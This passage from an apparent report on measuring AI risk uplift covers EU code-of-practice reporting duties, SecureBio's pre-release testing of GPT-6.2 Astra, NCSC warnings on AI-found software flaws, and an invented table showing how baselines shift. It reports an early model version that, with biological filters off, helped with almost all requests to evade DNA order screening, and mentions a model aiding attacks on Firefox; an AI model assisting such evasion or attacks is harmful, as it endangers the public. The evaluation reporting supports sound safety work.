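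The European Union's code of practice goes further for the developers that sign it. Its safety and security chapter requires light tests at set points during a model's life, and fuller ones depending on the results. Developers must update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have good reason to think their case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or because new developments have made their tests unrepresentative. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months.

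The six-month duty has an exception for models whose own abilities have not changed. This exception makes sense for absolute risk in a stable world, but marginal risk can change while the model stays the same, for example if a rival releases open weights or defenders close off the non-AI route. The developer would then have to update its report only if it recognized that the change had undermined its earlier case. If the model is open, the developer can use an updated report to warn defenders and influence the next release, but it can't recall the weights.

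Outside testers can act faster than regulators. SecureBio received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the separate biological filters turned off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA order screening, while earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. SecureBio finished its report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model publicly on November 17.

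The test led to a repair before anyone outside could use the model, though the versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout. But 18 days is too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's. SecureBio compared the model with experts' scores and with earlier models, so its report doesn't show how much more the model would help a novice than an internet search would. Its results for the model without safeguards are still useful to anyone preparing for an open model of similar ability.

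### Defenses and ordinary tools change too

Updating an assessment means measuring both the non-AI and AI routes again. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying in November that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Horne expected one because AI can find old, neglected flaws on a huge scale. Another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, thinks attackers will benefit more from AI because defenders can't yet use it as freely.

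Fixing flaws affects both routes, and the two measures of uplift can then move in opposite directions. In this invented example, defenders remove many easy flaws between two assessments:

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fixes | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3 |
| After the fixes | 2% | 12% | 10 points | 6 |

AI now adds half as many successful attacks per attempt, although the uplift ratio has doubled. An assessor who compared the new AI result with the old 10% baseline would find a difference of two percentage points and conclude that the model hardly mattered.

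Ordinary tools can also improve. Better automatic testing software, or a fresh supply of stolen passwords, would raise the success rate of people working without AI. That might shrink the model's contribution even as total risk went up. Since many of these tools now include AI, assessors need to record exactly which versions people in the non-AI group may use.

Software makers sometimes publish a fix before users receive it, and attackers can study the fix to work out the flaw. Skilled people could do this before language models existed. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox relied on the same delay, so the model mainly reduced the skill and labor required. Software makers can protect users from attackers with or without AI by shortening that delay.
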